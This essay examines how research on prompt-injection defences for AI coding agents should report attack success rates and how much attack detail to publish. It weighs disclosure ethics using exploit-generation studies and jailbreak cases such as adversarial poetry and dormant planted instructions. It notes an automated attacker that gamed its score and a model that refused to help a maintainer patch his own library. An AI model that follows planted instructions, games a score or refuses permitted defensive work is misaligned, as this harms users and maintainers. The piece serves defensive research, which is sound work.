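An attack that succeeds on about 6% of tries has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about a 95% chance in 50. The same arithmetic helps explain the contest. At a success rate of 0.2% per submission, 1,000 independent submissions would have an 86% chance of at least one success.

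The 45% figure assumes that attempts are independent, so the true rate could be lower or higher. If 5.81% of the attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating one randomly chosen attack ten times would still succeed only 5.81% of the time. The 45% figure fits an attacker who draws a new attack from the same pool for each try. An attacker who learns from failures can do better. In *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, a series of attempts that built on earlier replies succeeded more often than the same number of separate attempts.

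A result of zero also needs interpretation. If an attack has probability p of succeeding, the chance of 15,000 independent failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15000) ≈ 0.0002

The 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.02%, or one success in 5,000 attacks. If no attack succeeds in n trials, this bound is approximately 3/n. With 20 trials, as in the test of the full prompt-shield set, the exact bound is about 14%.

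The bound holds only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as those in the test. An adaptive attacker deliberately looks for attacks outside that distribution, so the bound doesn't limit how often a better attacker, or the same attacker with a new idea, will succeed.

The attacks in Deep and colleagues' study weren't independent either, because many were rewritten versions of earlier ones. A cautious reader could count each of the six runs as one trial. No successes in six trials gives an upper bound of 39% for the chance that another run of the same kind would succeed. The filter is probably much better than that at catching exact copies of secrets because of how it works, but the number of attacks adds little evidence for this.

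### What a paper needs to report

Readers need at least five things to judge a claim about protection.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attacker had the defence's description, code, settings or scores, and any earlier attacks to start from |
| Budget | Queries allowed per target, computing time or cost, and the model or people that did the attacking |
| Tries | The number of targets, attempts per target and repeated runs, and whether one success in many attempts counts as a break |
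| Uncertainty | An interval for each main result, and whether it treats attacks, targets or whole runs as independent |
| Failures | The categories of attack that got through, the methods that found nothing, and any runs left out |

The result of a test can depend considerably on what the attacker starts with. Kurakin and colleagues found that when Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, the defender resisted in 91% of scenarios if the attacker started from nothing, but in 73% if it had a library of strategies that had worked before.

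Munir and colleagues handle uncertainty and failures well. They generated 700 completions per model in each condition, discarded none, counted refusals and gave a 95% interval for every rate. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, report how far their detection score fell under adaptive attack, but not how often those attacks succeeded, how many queries they used or how uncertain the scores are.

A paper should report attack success rates both with and without the defence. *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for testing these attacks, reports a 71.8% relative reduction in attack success on a coding agent. That could mean a fall from 50% to 14% or from 5% to 1.4%, which would leave users with very different levels of risk. Reporting how many distinct techniques worked also helps, as *AutoPI* (2026) recommends, because a hundred successful attacks may all be versions of the same one.

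None of this requires a payload. An invented example shows how little space it takes:

> The attacker had the sanitizer's source code and default settings but not the coding model's parameters. A language model searched for attacks on 200 coding tasks, with up to 300 queries per task. The search cost $2,400 in total. It succeeded at least once on 46 tasks (23%, 95% interval 18 to 29%), compared with 120 tasks (60%) without the sanitizer. Of the 46 successes, 31 used misleading names and 15 used comments. A second search method found no successful attacks. We ran each search once and excluded no tasks.

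Readers can learn from this passage how strong the attacker was and where the sanitizer is weak. Attackers get only a hint that names are more likely to work than comments.

### What readers cannot check without the payloads

A reader of that passage must still trust that the 46 successes were real. Automated attackers sometimes score well without achieving the goal. During the test of StruQ, one learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, but outsiders can't repeat that check without the attacks themselves.

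Readers also can't tell whether a failed attack was a serious attempt or had a bug in it. As a control, the authors can run the same attack program against an unprotected tool or a defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure against the new defence means little. But the control doesn't prove that the attacker adapted well to the new defence. And without the payloads, nobody can confirm that the reported categories are right or that two successful attacks really differ.

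Withholding the attack program causes a longer-lasting problem, because later researchers can't rerun the attack. Kurakin and colleagues found that almost no published adaptive attackers can be rerun when a new frontier model comes out, because most teams share neither code nor attacking models for fear of misuse. The one openly available attacker they could reproduce broke only 2 of 80 scenarios. Publishing old payloads would not fully solve this problem, since they don't adapt when the defence changes. Giving reviewers private access would let them check the results at the time of publication but would not help later researchers.

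Outsiders can test a defence with their own attacks if they can run it. Nasr and colleagues therefore urge authors to release their defences in a form that people can easily query. They also urge authors to spend some time trying to break their defences by hand before release.

### Whether unlimited resources are too strict a standard

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day is not secure in the way a good cipher is.

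Someone who plants a comment on GitHub may never put that much into an attack. Only a minority of the attacks Nakibly and Babo found there were tailored to the agent they targeted. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attackers and are worth having as one layer among several.

But most of the attacks in their study needed few queries. Where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker doesn't need unlimited resources to make 110 queries, so the objection is weak for most of the 12 defences.

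CodeSentinel makes attacks noticeably harder, cutting the success rate on one commercial model from 18.32% to 5.81%. If 1,000 developers each met one such attack, the expected number of victims would fall from 183 to 58, a large benefit. But the defence would only briefly delay an attacker who can keep drawing new attacks against a single target, since the expected number of tries would rise from about 5 to 17.

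The strict standard is therefore right for a paper that calls its defence robust or secure, but too strict as a condition for publishing or using a defence. A paper can make a smaller claim, such as "stops about two-thirds of known attacks", and support it with a static test. A paper that claims its defence slows adaptive attackers should show how their success rate grows with their budget, as Kurakin and colleagues do by reporting results at two budgets.

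A partial defence also has to stop enough attacks to justify any loss of usefulness. Adding PIGuard to GPT-5 Mini cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 75% to 49%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 72% to 54%. Many developers would probably switch PIGuard off because of that drop.

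## Whether withholding attack detail protects anyone

Leaving the payloads out of a paper makes its results harder to check and its attacks harder to rerun. Authors should leave them out only if doing so keeps somebody safe. Security researchers disagreed about this long before AI agents could write working attacks, and now that agents can, much of the case for secrecy is weaker.

### Whether injection strings resemble unpatched flaws

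In a November 2025 essay, the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox criticized AI testers who post libraries of attack prompts online. *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (Miessler, 2025) quotes much of the essay and replies to it. Cox argues that a vendor who learns of an ordinary bug can fix it, but a vendor who hardens a model against one prompt, or 50,000, leaves an almost endless supply of variants. An attacker can keep changing any published prompt until a version gets through, so on this view publication gives attackers a head start and makes nobody safer.

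Miessler restates the argument in a form that more security researchers would accept. Researchers already agree that nobody should immediately publish a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can exploit before the vendor has a fix. People also objected to the release of Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits, most of them for known flaws, but testers now use it routinely. If injection has no complete patch and attackers move faster than defenders, then injection strings look more like zero-days than like Metasploit modules.

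Miessler still rejects the comparison. He argues that defenders who know how attacks work can build better controls, and that a control that stops 50 to 90% of attacks is worth having. He also thinks attackers didn't need the strings, since serious attackers already knew how to combine and vary them automatically, and AI models would soon build a system to do this from a single prompt.

The point about partial controls is right, but it supports publishing how an attack works more than publishing its exact text. Miessler seems to accept this in practice, since the testers he knows share techniques and categories but withhold the strings that worked against their clients. So he and Cox disagree less than they appear to, at least about strings that still work against somebody's system.

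His claim about what attackers already know is empirical, and in 2025 he had little evidence for it. He cites a review of offensive security tools that his own AI system carried out, and he describes the results as mixed but favourable to openness.

### Payloads, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways a true statement can help someone do harm. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a well-prepared person can develop without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially potent option, even one already public, because an adversary with countless options has to search for the effective ones.

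A payload is a data hazard. The idea of misleading a model by renaming variables is an idea hazard, though a mild one now that several papers describe it. The attention hazard is the easiest to overlook in a paper on a defence. A table that ranks attacks by success rate is an example, because it shortens the attacker's search even if it contains no payloads. The appendix on adaptive attacks in the CodeSentinel paper has this effect.

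Secrecy can also create a hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. An author who announces that an attack is too dangerous to describe tells every reader that it exists and works, which is sometimes the most useful thing to know. It's safer to leave the payload out without drawing attention to the omission.

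Bostrom deliberately doesn't estimate how common or serious any of these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of publishing. An author can use his vocabulary to notice a risk, but not to show that withholding detail would reduce it.

### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, come closer to testing whether withholding attack detail protects anyone. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 language model in 2019, when both OpenAI and its critics were borrowing arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe object that those arguments depend on facts about software bugs that may not hold elsewhere.

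In the paper's analysis, how much attackers gain depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other, and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the knowledge but too little to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the author releases. Ready-to-run code extends it to people with very little skill, while a new insight matters most to capable attackers who had nearly discovered it themselves.

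On the defenders' side, they ask whether defenders already knew the information, how many more people will work on the problem after publication, whether a good fix exists and how easily it will spread. For ordinary software bugs, a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically.

Door locks are hard to fix after an attack on them is published. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, which locksmiths called irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

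Code-context injection falls between the two. Like the locks, it has no complete remedy, at least inside the model. But the company behind a hosted coding tool can add a confirmation step or a sandbox for all its customers at once, which no locksmith can do. Developers who run an open-weight model on their own machines have to make such changes themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, and a software patch can't fix those. That reason is much weaker for coding tools.

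Another of Shevlane and Dafoe's points applies closely to a sanitizer. The team behind Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, filtered the model's output through the matching detector. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make a detector freely available, whereas Nasr and colleagues want authors to release defences that anyone can query. Both groups are right about the effect, because the same access lets outside testers and attackers find weaknesses.

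They also reject the common excuse that publishing does no harm because the same material is already out or soon will be. They say a researcher should ask instead which decision the whole field ought to make. This is a good rule for an unpublished payload, because nobody would hold back if every author counted on somebody else to publish. It is less convincing for a payload that anyone can already download, since reprinting it mostly draws more attention to it.

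Hall and colleagues argue for openness because the vulnerability is the flaw itself, not a particular attack on it, so hiding the attack doesn't stop anyone else from finding the flaw. Published attacks also teach other designers which mistakes to avoid. The strength of this case depends on how easily others can find the flaw, which has changed quickly.

### The cohttp case

Anil Madhavapeddy helps maintain cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a path traversal flaw, which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder a website is supposed to serve. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes what followed.

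He asked AI agents to investigate how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused on security grounds, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems. His agent also wrote an exploit for a local server in under a minute. He posted the fix publicly so that others could review it, and about ten minutes later his own website was receiving probes for the same kind of flaw. He concluded that automated tools monitor public repositories and that embargoes no longer delay attackers for long.

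Schneier (2026) repeated the story to a much larger audience in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*. He also included the programmer Simon Willison's view that discovery this fast looks incompatible with current embargo practices. Neither Schneier nor Willison added new evidence.

The exploit is the more convincing part of the story, although the agent had more information than "rumour" suggests. It had the right code and knew which kind of mistake to look for. Path traversal is also an old, well-documented type of flaw that is easy to test for.

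The probes may have been ordinary background scanning. Bots try path traversal on web servers constantly, whatever software the servers run, and Madhavapeddy gives no count of such probes from before the fix. If they arrive independently at an average rate of r per minute, the chance of seeing at least one in any ten-minute window is:

1 − e^(−10r)

If a site normally gets one such probe a day, the chance of one arriving in any given ten minutes is 0.7%, so the timing would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. The chance rises to 15% at one probe an hour and 81% at ten an hour. A week of earlier logs would probably be enough to tell whether the timing was a coincidence, as would logs from an unrelated website for the same ten minutes.

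The probes came after the corrected code was public, so even if they were a response to the fix, they would show that attackers read patches quickly, not that attackers can work from a vague description.

### The marimo and Langflow cases

An attacker exploited a flaw in marimo, an open-source Python notebook for data analysis, when no exploit code was public, according to Paganini's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026). The flaw, disclosed on April 8, 2026, let outsiders run commands without logging in. The security company Sysdig saw the first exploitation 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure (*Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE*, 2026). The attacker finished stealing credentials in under three minutes (Paganini, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on April 23 (GCVE, *CVE-2026-39987*, 2026).

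So withholding the exploit protected marimo's users for less than ten hours. But the advisory was detailed. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the maintainers naming the entry point that lacked a login check and contrasting it with others that had one. A competent web programmer could have written an attack from that description without AI. When a flaw is this simple, describing it precisely reveals almost as much as publishing the exploit.

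Madhavapeddy also cites Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, where the same step took 20 hours.

The third figure he cites, from Google's M-Trends report, is the mean time from patch to exploitation, which fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days now. On average, exploitation now comes before the patch. That is bad for users, but it is poor evidence about the effects of disclosure. An attacker who exploits a flaw before its patch exists can't have learned about it from the patch, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull the average below zero.

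### How much a description helps an AI agent

The most quoted measurement, from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. The paper tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known software flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them when given their descriptions from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws, and 7% without the descriptions. GPT-3.5, eight open-source models and the vulnerability scanners in the test exploited none.

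These percentages represent 13 flaws and one flaw. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 60% to 98%. The choice of flaws also mattered. *FORGE* (2026) compares later tests, in which the best agents scored 13% on 40 critical web application flaws, while a system specialized for JavaScript packages scored 77%.

The most direct follow-up tests in 2026 start from a patch, which reveals more than a description. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic gave six of the company's models 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models received the changed code, the component's name and the severity rating, but no advisory and no example that triggered the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Users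 received a fix a median of 19 days after it became public.

For 21 flaws in the core of Windows, the models worked without source code, from the old and new compiled programs, automated comparisons of the two, and Microsoft's short advisories. Mythos Preview built eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each.

| Test | What the agent had | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | Public description | 13 of 15 |
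| GPT-4, 2024 | No description | 1 of 15 |
| Mythos Preview on Firefox, 2026 | Source code of the fix | 8 of 18 |
| Mythos Preview on Windows, 2026 | Compiled programs and short advisory | 8 of 21 |

The targets in the last two rows were much harder, so the lower percentages don't mean that agents got worse. In the same tests, Opus 4.8 built only two Firefox exploits and none for Windows. *ExploitBench* (2026) found a similar gap on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chromium browsers. Public models mostly stopped short of gaining control, while an unreleased model used 18 of 41 bugs to run code of its choice.

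Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that by October 2026, GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM 5.3. Epoch puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in this field, so a safeguard on the leading closed models can delay an attacker by only about that long.

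None of these experiments varies the amount of detail finely enough to show where secrecy starts to matter. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use a suitable design in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*. They give a model one of six levels of information, from the vulnerability's description alone to official advisories and related material from GitHub, and ask it to draft an exploit. A language model then grades the drafts, so a high grade doesn't prove that an exploit runs. An equivalent study of code-context injection could give agents first an attack's category, then its algorithm, then a payload, and count the successful attacks at each level.

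None of these tests show how publication changes the number of attacks either. Measuring that would require comparing similar flaws with and without a published exploit over the same period. Without matching the flaws this way, the comparison would mislead, because researchers and criminals are both drawn to easily exploited flaws in widely used software.

### Agents that break published defences

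A paper on a sanitizer also raises the question of whether an agent can read about a defence and defeat it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on defences for image classifiers. Their agent received a defence's code, could also receive the paper describing it, and had to alter images so that the protected classifier would get them wrong.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that had been rewritten as tidy teaching exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on 51 implementations from real research projects, broke 11 of them. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

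Giving the agent the defence's paper didn't help and sometimes hurt. Even a paper describing a successful attack on the same defence made no significant difference. These results are probably due to how weak the agents were, so they are poor evidence that authors can safely publish everything. Most agents failed before the description could have helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Agents have become much better at programming since then.

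By March 2026, AI agents were inventing attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave them a library of existing attack programs, the programs' past results and a script for scoring new ones. The agents' methods beat all of the more than 30 existing ones in tests of jailbreaking and prompt injection. Methods developed on small, unrelated models also worked against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. These attacks need access to a model's parameters, so an attacker can't run them directly on a closed commercial model.

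*Claudini* doesn't report what the agents would have achieved without the library, so it can't show how much the published attacks contributed. Kurakin and colleagues made that comparison when Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, and the library of earlier strategies tripled its success rate. This is the most direct evidence that a collection of attacks helps an automated attacker. The library contained strategies, which a paper can easily reveal without printing any payloads.

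Advocates of openness can also cite this research. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences for image classifiers that later analysis showed were ineffective. Without those analyses, people might still be relying on them. But the outsiders who did the analyses needed details of the defences, and often did not need anyone else's payloads. Publishing code was not always enough either, since Carlini and colleagues could get the code to run for only 46 of the 211 suitable papers that had made it public.

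### What carries over to code-context injection

The results on patches don't transfer directly to code-context injection, because that weakness is in a model's behaviour, where there is no faulty line to find and no corrected version to compare it with. A bug like the one in cohttp is at a particular place in public source code, so an agent can use a hint to narrow its search, read the code, and confirm what it finds with a test on a local server.

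An attacker has to experiment to find wording that works, but this often takes few resources, as the searches by Jenko and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues showed. It is common knowledge that coding tools read comments written by strangers, so an attacker doesn't need a hint to start, and keeping the general category of attack secret would protect almost nobody.

No patch will end code-context injection in general, so an embargo makes most sense for flaws that vendors can fix in the tool around the model, such as a setting that lets an agent send data out without asking. For these flaws, the marimo case shows how quickly attackers can turn a precise advisory into an attack. That speed is one reason for the pressure to shorten disclosure deadlines.

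Payloads also tend to stop working sooner than many exploits, because a provider can replace the model behind a hosted coding tool overnight. The example that Štorek and colleagues published against GitHub Copilot had already stopped working when it came out. By contrast, *CyberBinGym* (2026) points out that critical systems can go months or years without an available patch. An old exploit works on them the whole time. Even against an unchanged model, the same injection can succeed on one try and fail on the next, so SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) advises testers to retry attacks and record the conditions under which they worked.

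A program that generates payloads stays useful longer than the payloads themselves, because its owner can run it again on a new model. Authors who remove the payloads from a paper but release the generator, as Jenko and colleagues did, have withheld the part that would have become outdated first.

### What a high-level description still prevents

A high-level description still stops people from copying an attack. Someone with no skill who finds a working payload in a paper can paste it into a hundred bug reports. If the paper is limited to the observation that misleading comments sometimes work, that person has to write and test an attack, and many won't bother.

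There is some evidence that some attackers copy attacks rather than write their own. Most of the attacks Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub showed no sign of tailoring to the project's own agent. Copied attacks would look like this, but so would attacks written from scratch by someone who didn't bother to tailor them.

But lack of skill is less of an obstacle than it was. Lawfare describes a real intrusion in which Claude found exposed services, wrote the exploit code and collected the data, often with only vague instructions from the attacker. Lawfare adds that a model running on the attacker's own computer could now do the same work. An unskilled attacker who can get an agent to do this may not need to copy a published payload.

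Refusals by commercial models help a little. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits that used simple attempts to get round its safeguards. For the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, small changes to the prompts brought refusals below 10%. Stricter policies can also block defenders. In the cohttp case, Claude Fable refused to help a maintainer who was trying to protect his own users, and he then got what he needed from another model.

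Publishing only a high-level description of an attack does very little to stop a capable attacker with an agent. The attacker can generate new payloads, find existing ones in the cited papers, or rebuild the attack from its algorithm. Withholding the payloads adds perhaps an afternoon of work and a few dollars of expense.

Defenders can also generate payloads easily. A vendor that wants a thousand examples to train a detector can make them, often with attack code that is already public, so it loses little if a new paper prints none. As payloads become easier to make, printing them gives less help to both attackers and defenders.

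## Choosing how much attack detail to publish

Besides printing an attack or leaving it out, authors can name it without explaining it, explain it without giving an example, or release a program that carries it out. Each added level of detail helps defenders, reviewers and attackers by different amounts, so authors should decide on each one separately.

### Six levels of detail

In the table below, "reviewers" means anyone who checks a paper's claims, from peer reviewers to later researchers.

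| Level | What the paper gives | Defenders can | Reviewers can | Attackers can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | The kind of attack and its effect | See whether their tools are exposed | Check that the tests covered the main kinds of attack | Learn which kinds are worth trying |
| Mechanism | Why the attack works | Work on the cause | Judge whether the defence addresses the cause | Concentrate on one weakness |
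| Sanitized example | A harmless input that resembles a real attack | See where planted text sits and how it reads | Judge whether the attack is realistic | Imitate it |
| Template or algorithm | The steps for making payloads | Generate their own tests and training data | Rebuild the attack and roughly check the results | Make new payloads with some work |
| Payload dataset | The exact inputs | Start testing and training at once | Check the labels and rerun the same tests | Copy the payloads until they stop working |
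| Working attack code | A program that finds or delivers payloads | Attack their own tools whenever these change | Repeat the whole experiment | Automate attacks, including on new models |

A capable attacker with an AI agent can often build an attack from a description of its mechanism, so publishing more detail mostly helps people with less skill or patience. The danger also doesn't rise evenly down the table, since an algorithm that generates payloads can remain useful after the payloads it produced stop working.

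Sanitized examples are the hardest to get right. A payload has a goal and a wording, and the wording gets it past the model. If an author replaces the harmful goal with a harmless one but keeps the wording, a reader can put the harmful goal back. Changing the wording too makes the example safe, but reviewers learn less about the real attack from it. For code-context injection, a reasonable compromise is to show where the planted text sat in the file and what the assistant did next, and to summarize the wording in a phrase. The author should also state that the example doesn't work, so nobody mistakes it for a test.

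A paper can give more detail about some attacks than others. The CodeSentinel paper, for example, describes borrowed attacks only by category but gives the steps for its own.

### What recent papers chose

Munir and colleagues released nearly everything behind their study of planted comments, including the prompts, the program that ran the models, the models' completions and the detectors that scored them. In their ethics statement, they concede that this makes the attack easier to reproduce, but argue that the attack needs little specialized knowledge anyway and that measuring it helps people build defences.

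That argument is convincing for this dataset. The comments ask for insecure code in plain words, so an attacker who copied one would save a few minutes at most. Defenders gain more, because anyone building a tool to screen a model's output can test it on the 7,000 completions produced under attack. The detectors flagged a weakness in about 6,000 of them.

The release also lets outsiders fix the study's main flaw. The rate of weak code was 77 to 92% under attack and only 1.7 to 5.1% on benign tasks, but the tasks differed in more than the instruction. Every attack task was a piece of a web application in which a visitor's input reaches a sensitive operation, while most of the benign tasks were ordinary Python with little opportunity for such mistakes. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and say that pairs of tasks differing only in the instruction would isolate its effect. Because the 700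 attack tasks are public, another team can write those pairs.

Other researchers have also published attack details. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) released its materials, including methods for generating injection attacks, while acknowledging that others could misuse them. JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks, requires submissions to be released openly, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). Part of the reasoning behind JailbreakBench, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), is that easier comparison should speed up research on attacks and lead to stronger defences, and that training models on known jailbreaks is a promising defence.

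Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They wrote 20 harmful requests as poems, which drew unsafe answers 62% of the time across 25 models. The paper prints none of these poems, only a harmless one about a baker's oven. In WIRED's *Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon* (2025), the researchers call the real poems too dangerous to share, but add that the method is "probably easier than one might think". Landymore, in *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, quotes Prandi as calling the poems something "that almost everybody can do". Schneier said in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the researchers should release their data.

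Two teams called their attacks easy, but one concluded that it should publish and the other that it should not. Ease is a better argument for publishing than for withholding. Once the paper's title had revealed that poetry works as an attack, anyone who could write a poem, or ask a model for one, had most of what they needed. Bisconti and colleagues showed this by having a model turn 1,200 known harmful prompts into verse, which raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8% to 43%.

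The best reason to withhold the poems is that eight of the 20 asked for help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, where one success could do far more harm than an insecure web page. But the team could have considered the other 12 separately. The baker poem is a poor substitute because its request is harmless, so a model has no reason to refuse it. Readers can't use it to test a model or to judge how clearly the real poems asked for something dangerous.

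*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, withholds the prompts that succeeded and offers them to researchers who ask. It argues that the general strategies are already in the literature and that the exact wording would help attackers more than it would help research. It also releases the testing framework and acknowledges that someone could use it to probe models for weaknesses. The withheld prompts are therefore probably worth less to an attacker than the released software.

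Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, faced a harder decision because their attack was new and worked on widely used products. It plants instructions that stay inactive until a later event triggers them. In small trials on nine commercial agents, most of them coding tools, it succeeded 43 to 83% of the time, compared with at most 3% for the same goals stated as immediate commands. They are withholding the dataset until vendors have had time to respond, and will then give vetted researchers the detector and the attack generator on request.

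Holding back this dataset makes it harder for vendors to improve their detectors. Existing detectors did badly on dormant instructions because they hadn't been trained on any. With detectors retrained on generated examples, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with 34.3% with no defence. Vendors without the dataset can still make their own, since the paper describes how the generator assembles its examples, but attackers can read the same description. A short delay is easier to justify here than permanent restriction, because the main benefit of holding back the dataset is to give vendors a head start.

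### The MLCommons rules

The most detailed disclosure policy comes from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. In its October 2026 jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues reported that attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models. They publish an overall grade for each model, average results across models by type of harm and type of attack, the scoring rules, and the error rates of the automated judge. They withhold the prompts, templates, procedures and code, and don't name the specific attacks.

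All the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a diligent attacker could find many of them. Keeping them secret does more to protect the benchmark than to stop attackers, because a developer who knows the test can train a model on it, which raises the score without making the model much safer.

That reason is strong for a test that developers will face again but weak for a paper that evaluates one sanitizer once. Following the MLCommons rules in such a paper would make its results much harder to check and bring little benefit. If the researchers hope others will reuse their test, they can publish part of it and keep the rest private, as MLCommons does with its general safety benchmark, which has a public practice set and a private official set.

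MLCommons has a more widely useful way of making these decisions. It treats every release as irreversible and considers the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. It asks how severe and widespread the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. It also asks whether the content has a lawful use, whether attackers lack information or lack materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

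MLCommons's decisions differ even between equally grave subjects. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more specific than averages across all the models. It was just as careful about child sexual exploitation, but it expects to publish results for individual models in future because child-safety experts said these would help organizations that respond to abuse.

Some publishers withhold results because they are too uncertain, not because they would help attackers. MLCommons won't publish a model's results by type of harm until it can give a margin of error. It can't yet, because the automated judge makes too many mistakes and each type of harm has only 24 starting prompts. Waiting for a margin of error is sensible for defence papers too, since a wrong claim that a named product is vulnerable can harm its maker and mislead its users.

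### Weighing the harm against the gain

A simple formula can show what a decision depends on:

added harm = N × u × s × L

N is the number of attackers who would read the extra detail and try to use it, u is the share of them who could not have got it elsewhere, s is the success rate of their attacks, and L is the average loss from a successful attack. The formula assumes each attacker makes one attempt, so if each makes ten, the harm is ten times as large.

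The defenders' gain is P × L, where P is the number of attacks that would have succeeded if the authors had not published the detail. P should include the benefit of outside checking, because people who learn that a defence doesn't work can stop relying on it. Both sides of the comparison should cover only the level of detail under discussion, so an author who has already published the algorithm should ask what the payloads would add.

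Suppose a team is deciding whether to release 500 payloads for an attack that other papers have already described. All the numbers here are invented. The team guesses that 200 attackers would try to use the payloads, that 5% of them could not have got equivalents elsewhere, that 10% of the attacks would succeed, and that each success would cost $50,000:

200 × 0.05 × 0.10 × $50,000 = $50,000

This is the cost of one extra successful attack. The team also expects vendors to train better detectors on the payloads, which would stop three attacks and save $150,000. The team should publish because the expected savings exceed the cost.

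If the attack is new and 60% of the attackers could not have got the payloads elsewhere, the added harm rises to $600,000, or 12 successful attacks, and the team should withhold the payloads. The table shows how far each input would have to change from its original value, with the others unchanged, for the harm to equal the gain.

| Input | Original guess | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reached (N) | 200 | 600 |
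| Share who could not get it elsewhere (u) | 5% | 15% |
| Success rate (s) | 10% | 30% |
| Attacks that defenders stop (P) | 3 | 1 |
| Loss per attack (L) | $50,000 | None |

Each of the first four has to change by a factor of three. In practice, u is the most likely to change that much, because it can range from near zero for a payload that anyone can download to near 100% for one that nobody else has.

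Authors can also estimate u better than the other inputs. They can search for published equivalents of the payloads, or they can give an AI agent in an isolated test environment the draft paper without the payloads and count how often it produces working ones. If the test agent succeeds nine times out of ten, the payloads add little for attackers with a similar agent, but they probably add a lot if it keeps failing.

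The loss per attack has no break-even value because it appears on both sides of the comparison. It matters only when the attacks that publication causes are more or less harmful than those it prevents. For example, the payloads might work on a tool that hospitals use and cannot quickly update, while the improved detectors protect only hobby projects.

Rare disasters are the main difficulty for this method. If one successful attack in 10,000 spread through a popular software package and cost $10 billion, that alone would add $1 million to the average loss, 20 times the original figure. Nobody can estimate such a probability well, so the MLCommons practice of looking at the worst realistic harm is more useful here than an average. For most payloads that lead to ordinary web vulnerabilities, the formula is probably good enough to show which facts the authors should find out.

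### Checking what authors withhold

#### Controlled review

In a controlled review, an outsider examines the private material under an agreement not to disclose it and reports whether it supports the published claims. MLCommons keeps its prompts, the models' responses, human judgements and scores for this purpose. The reviewer can rerun attacks, read the responses and look for mislabelled cases, which are most of the checks a sceptical reader would want to make.

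Everyone else has to trust the reviewer, so the reviewer's independence matters a lot. As of October 2026, the reviewer of the MLCommons attack code was one of the consortium's own member organizations. That is better than no review, but a review by an organization with no stake in the benchmark would be more convincing.

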